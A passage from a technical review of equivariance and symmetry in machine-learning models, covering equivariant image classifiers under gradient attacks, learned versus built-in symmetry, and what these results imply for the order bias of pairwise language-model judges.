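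A quantity that is the same in all frameworks may also leave out information a judge needs. Suppose a white lie has a value of +1 in one moral framework and −1 in another. The magnitude is invariant, since it is 1 in both. It shows that the lie matters morally, but not whether it is right or wrong.

Neither post reports an experiment, on evaluators or on anything else.

### Changes that go only one way

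Category theory offers a more precise way to deal with changes that have no inverse. It describes a system as a set of objects connected by arrows, and an arrow need not have a reverse. Maruyama (2025), in *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition*, uses it to generalise equivariance. Let X(u) be a change that turns data of type a into data of type b, let Φ compute the features of each type, and let Y(u) be the matching change to the features. The condition is

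Φ_b( X(u) x ) = Y(u) Φ_a(x)

so changing the data and then computing the features gives the same result as computing the features and then changing them. This is ordinary equivariance if every change can be undone, but the equation also makes sense if some can't.

In Maruyama's application, a phone's motion sensors record movement along three axes, and the one-way change replaces the three readings with their overall magnitude. The readings (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both become 5, so the direction is lost.

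Minifying a program would fit the same scheme. An evaluator could score a full program separately for correctness and readability, and a minified program for correctness only. The matching change to the features would then drop the readability score, and the condition would require the correctness score to stay the same. This formalizes the imagined monitor's specification for minified scripts. It works because a program defines minification exactly. Nobody has such a definition for "a clearer version of this answer", so the condition can't be applied to it in the same way.

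Maruyama tested the method on recordings of six activities. At test time he shifted the recordings in time, changed each sensor's gain (signal strength) and rotated its axes at random. All the classifiers were linear models trained on undistorted recordings. The table gives their average accuracy over five sets of distortions.

| Changes that the features ignore | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (raw signals) | 17.7% |
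| Timing and gain | 44.1% |
| Timing and orientation | 59.0% |
| Timing, gain and orientation | 64.2% |

Guessing among six activities would be right about 17% of the time, so the raw signals were nearly useless under these distortions. A fairer baseline would have included distorted recordings in its training data. The experiment also gives little evidence about one-way changes, because time shifts, changes of gain and rotations can all be undone, which makes them ordinary group transformations. Reducing three axes to a magnitude is one-way, but that step was used to ignore rotation and was not one of the distortions.

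### Equivariant image classifiers under attack

Researchers have tested on image classifiers whether symmetry under one set of changes also protects a model against others. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) built networks that are equivariant to quarter turns, some of which also have layers for changes of scale. They then attacked these networks with small pixel changes, which neither symmetry covers.

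They used two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates how the classifier's loss depends on each pixel, then changes each pixel's value once, by the full amount allowed, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps within the same limit and recalculates the direction each time. The usual defence is adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data.

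On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with ten fully equivariant layers and no adversarial training classified 65.0% of images correctly under a PGD attack at strength 0.01. The appendix provides the baseline needed to interpret this result, an ordinary convolutional network with adversarial training.

| Attack and strength | Equivariant, no adversarial training | Ordinary, adversarial training |
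|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.01 | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| PGD, 0.02 | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 52.4% | 54.0% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 37.8% | 42.1% |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 67.1% | 66.1% |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 60.2% | 57.3% |

The equivariant network nearly matched adversarial training under PGD and did slightly better under FGSM at the two strengths shown. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, since the networks differ in both architecture and training. The right control is an ordinary network without adversarial training. The paper only plots that network's accuracy for CIFAR-10, but it gives exact figures for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. There, PGD at strength 0.01 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 2.5%, while a design with rotation and scale branches kept 29.6%.

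These differences are large, but they depend on the attack. At strength 0.05, the fully equivariant network's accuracy was 22 points lower under PGD than under FGSM, compared with 15 points for the adversarially trained network. Both attacks rely on the network's own gradients, so a network whose gradients are misleading can seem more robust than it is. An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a useful check.

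The benefit also depends on the images. The researchers attacked images that already had one of 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog or noise, and the table gives the average accuracy over all 19.

| Network | Strength 0.01 | Strength 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Rotation branch beside an ordinary one | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Rotation and scale branches beside an ordinary one | 2.95% | 0.05% |
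| The same three branches with learned weights | 3.0% | 0.07% |
| Rotation layer in sequence with ordinary layers | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Only one of the four equivariant designs did better than the ordinary network on damaged images. At strength 0.01, the design with a rotation branch beat the ordinary network on all 19 kinds of damage, while the design with both rotation and scale branches did worse than the ordinary network on all 19. On undamaged images, however, the design with both branches was the most robust of the five. A developer who tested only undamaged images would therefore have picked a design that does worse than the ordinary network when images are blurred or noisy.

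The four designs in this table also contain ordinary layers, so none is exactly equivariant as a whole. An exact guarantee therefore can't explain why the rotation branch did better.

### A theorem about changes outside the orbit

Wang, Uddin and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, part of which is sound. A classifier's margin is how far its chosen class scores above another class. If the margin can't change faster than L per unit of distance, no attack smaller than margin/L can close it. With a margin of 2 and an L of 10, the classifier is safe against changes smaller than 0.2. In an equivariant network, under the paper's assumptions, the margin and its rate of change are the same for every rotated version of an image, so the safe distance is too. But the argument doesn't show that this distance is large, and it could be 0.0002 at every rotation.

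A second theorem concerns changes outside the orbit. It splits a small change δ into a part δ_G that runs along the orbit and a part δ_⊥ at right angles to it, and claims that

‖∇f(x + δ_⊥) − ∇f(x)‖ ≫ ‖∇f(x + δ_G) − ∇f(x)‖

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output and ≫ means "is much greater than". The proof argues that the gradient barely changes along the orbit. For the other direction, it observes that symmetry sets no limit, so the gradient "may vary substantially". That something may vary doesn't imply that it does, so the proof assumes the inequality instead of deriving it.

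The inequality is false for f(x) = ‖x‖², the squared distance from the centre of a plane. This function is invariant to every rotation, and its gradient is 2x. Starting from the point (1, 0), a step of 0.1 along the unit circle and a step of 0.1 away from the centre change the gradient by the same amount, 0.2.

Even a correct version of the theorem would not explain the experiments. It would imply that the gradient is less stable outside the orbit, where attacks take place, and the paper describes such networks as still susceptible there. The theorem also requires an orbit along which an input can move continuously, but the experiments use only the four quarter turns. Each orbit is therefore at most four separate images, and any sufficiently small change to an image leaves the orbit. The measured robustness may be real, but it needs another explanation, such as smoother filters or a different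 number of parameters.

Vision models have proved difficult to make robust to several kinds of change at once. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) studies defences against pixel changes, spatial changes and combinations of the two. Alternating between the kinds of attack during training was critical for a reasonable balance, but the best combined method did worse than models specialised for a single setting in all settings but one. This suggests a trade-off, though a larger model or a better training method might reduce it.

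For language evaluators, the results on images are only an analogy. A pixel can change by a hundredth of its range, whereas the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole character. The reward models that Wu and colleagues trained on paraphrases also became more robust to most other changes, so text may not involve the same trade-off. The logic of invariance does carry over. A symmetry condition constrains how the outputs within one orbit relate to each other, but not how they relate to the outputs for other orbits. An answer and its paraphrase are in different orbits of the swap group, just as an image and its attacked version are in different orbits of the rotation group.

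### Built-in and learned symmetry

If exact symmetry only helps within its group, a developer might prefer to have the model learn the symmetry from examples, since robustness to paraphrase requires that kind of training anyway. The most detailed measurements of how well this works come from models of molecules. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) studied three tasks in which the output should rotate with the molecule. The models had no built-in symmetry and learned from randomly rotated examples.

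For squared error, they measure the cost of imperfect symmetry by the variance that group averaging would remove. For a pairwise judge with scores b + d and b − d in the two orders, and a correct preference t, the split is

average loss = (d − t)² + b²

so the cost of imperfect symmetry is the square of the position preference b.

On the molecular tasks, the share of the total loss due to imperfect symmetry fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which took minutes. The speed hardly depended on the number of parameters (from 1 million to 400 million) or the amount of data. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since learning the symmetry was a much easier optimisation problem than learning to predict well. In force prediction, however, models trained on only 500 or 5,000 molecules became less equivariant again as training continued. In a model that generates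 protein structures, imperfect symmetry still accounted for about 6% of the loss at one noise level after a million steps.

A share of 2% can be less reassuring for a judge than for a model of forces. Suppose a judge's average loss is 1 and 2% of it comes from the order of the answers, with the same b for every pair. Then b is √0.02, or 0.14 points, and the judge picks a different winner in each order whenever its preference d is smaller than b. This would never matter on clear cases, but it could affect many verdicts on a set of nearly equal answers. A developer who trains a judge on both orders of every pair should therefore report the flip rate as well as the loss.

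The case for building symmetry in depends on how much extra computing and training it requires. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models with built-in 3D rotation improved with scale much as ordinary models did, but could run 10 to 100 times slower, partly because their code was less optimised. An ordinary model can therefore take many more training steps in the same computing time, which may help more than removing the last 2% of the loss. For unordered sets, they note, symmetric designs are the norm because a transformer only has to leave out its position encoding. A judge falls between these two cases. The attention calculation in a design like Set-LLM is no slower, but a pre-trained language model needs a new mask and further training before it works well that way.

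Symmetry learned from transformed examples may also be less stable than symmetry built into the network. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) compares the two approaches mathematically. Under a condition on the network's layers, the symmetric settings of the weights at which training would come to rest are the same for both. But some that are stable in a symmetric network are unstable in an ordinary one trained on transformed examples. Similarly, a marble in a dip along the top of a ridge stays there if it can move only along the ridge, but if it can also move sideways, a slight push sends it down the slope. Training on transformed examples can likewise move the weights away from a symmetric solution in a direction that a symmetric network doesn't have.

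The theorem assumes that training covers the whole group evenly. This is usually not exactly true, but for a judge that compares two answers, training on both orders of every pair satisfies the assumption exactly. The theorem also assumes that the network's fixed operations respect the symmetry, which the causal mask in an ordinary judge does not. It does not apply to paraphrases, because they do not form a group.

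The benefit of exact equivariance is clearest when the training data cover only part of the symmetry group. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained small models on a laptop to predict the effects of actions on objects. The models were trained on a limited range of orientations and tested on the others. The equivariant model's error was the same at unfamiliar orientations as at familiar ones (a ratio of 1.00). For a larger ordinary model, the ratio was 12.7 in a two-dimensional task and 17.2 in a three-dimensional one. Training the ordinary model on rotated examples from the whole group reduced the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46.

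Rotated examples thus removed most, but not all, of the problem. The larger ordinary model did at least as well as the equivariant model on familiar orientations, so the equivariant model's advantage was limited to unfamiliar ones. Wang also notes that flatness carries competence over to new orientations but does not create it. In the three-dimensional task, the equivariant model's error was about 0.43, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting that nothing will change.

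The argument also applies in full to a judge, because it relies only on the symmetry. If a judge is exactly equivariant to order, its accuracy is the same whether the better answer comes first or second, but that accuracy could be 95% or 55%. Wang also warns against counting each ratio of 1.00 as new evidence, since the mathematics forces it and a different result would only mean the code has a mistake. Set-LLM's flip rate of zero under reordering likewise confirms that the implementation is correct but doesn't measure how well the model judges.

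Wang found that an equivariant model does not make the whole system symmetric if another part breaks the symmetry. When a planner used the model's predictions to choose actions, the results were exactly the same at every orientation only if the planner preserved the symmetry too. The code around a judge model can also break symmetry. If the model gives two answers equal scores and the code picks whichever came first, the verdict depends on order even though the scores do not.
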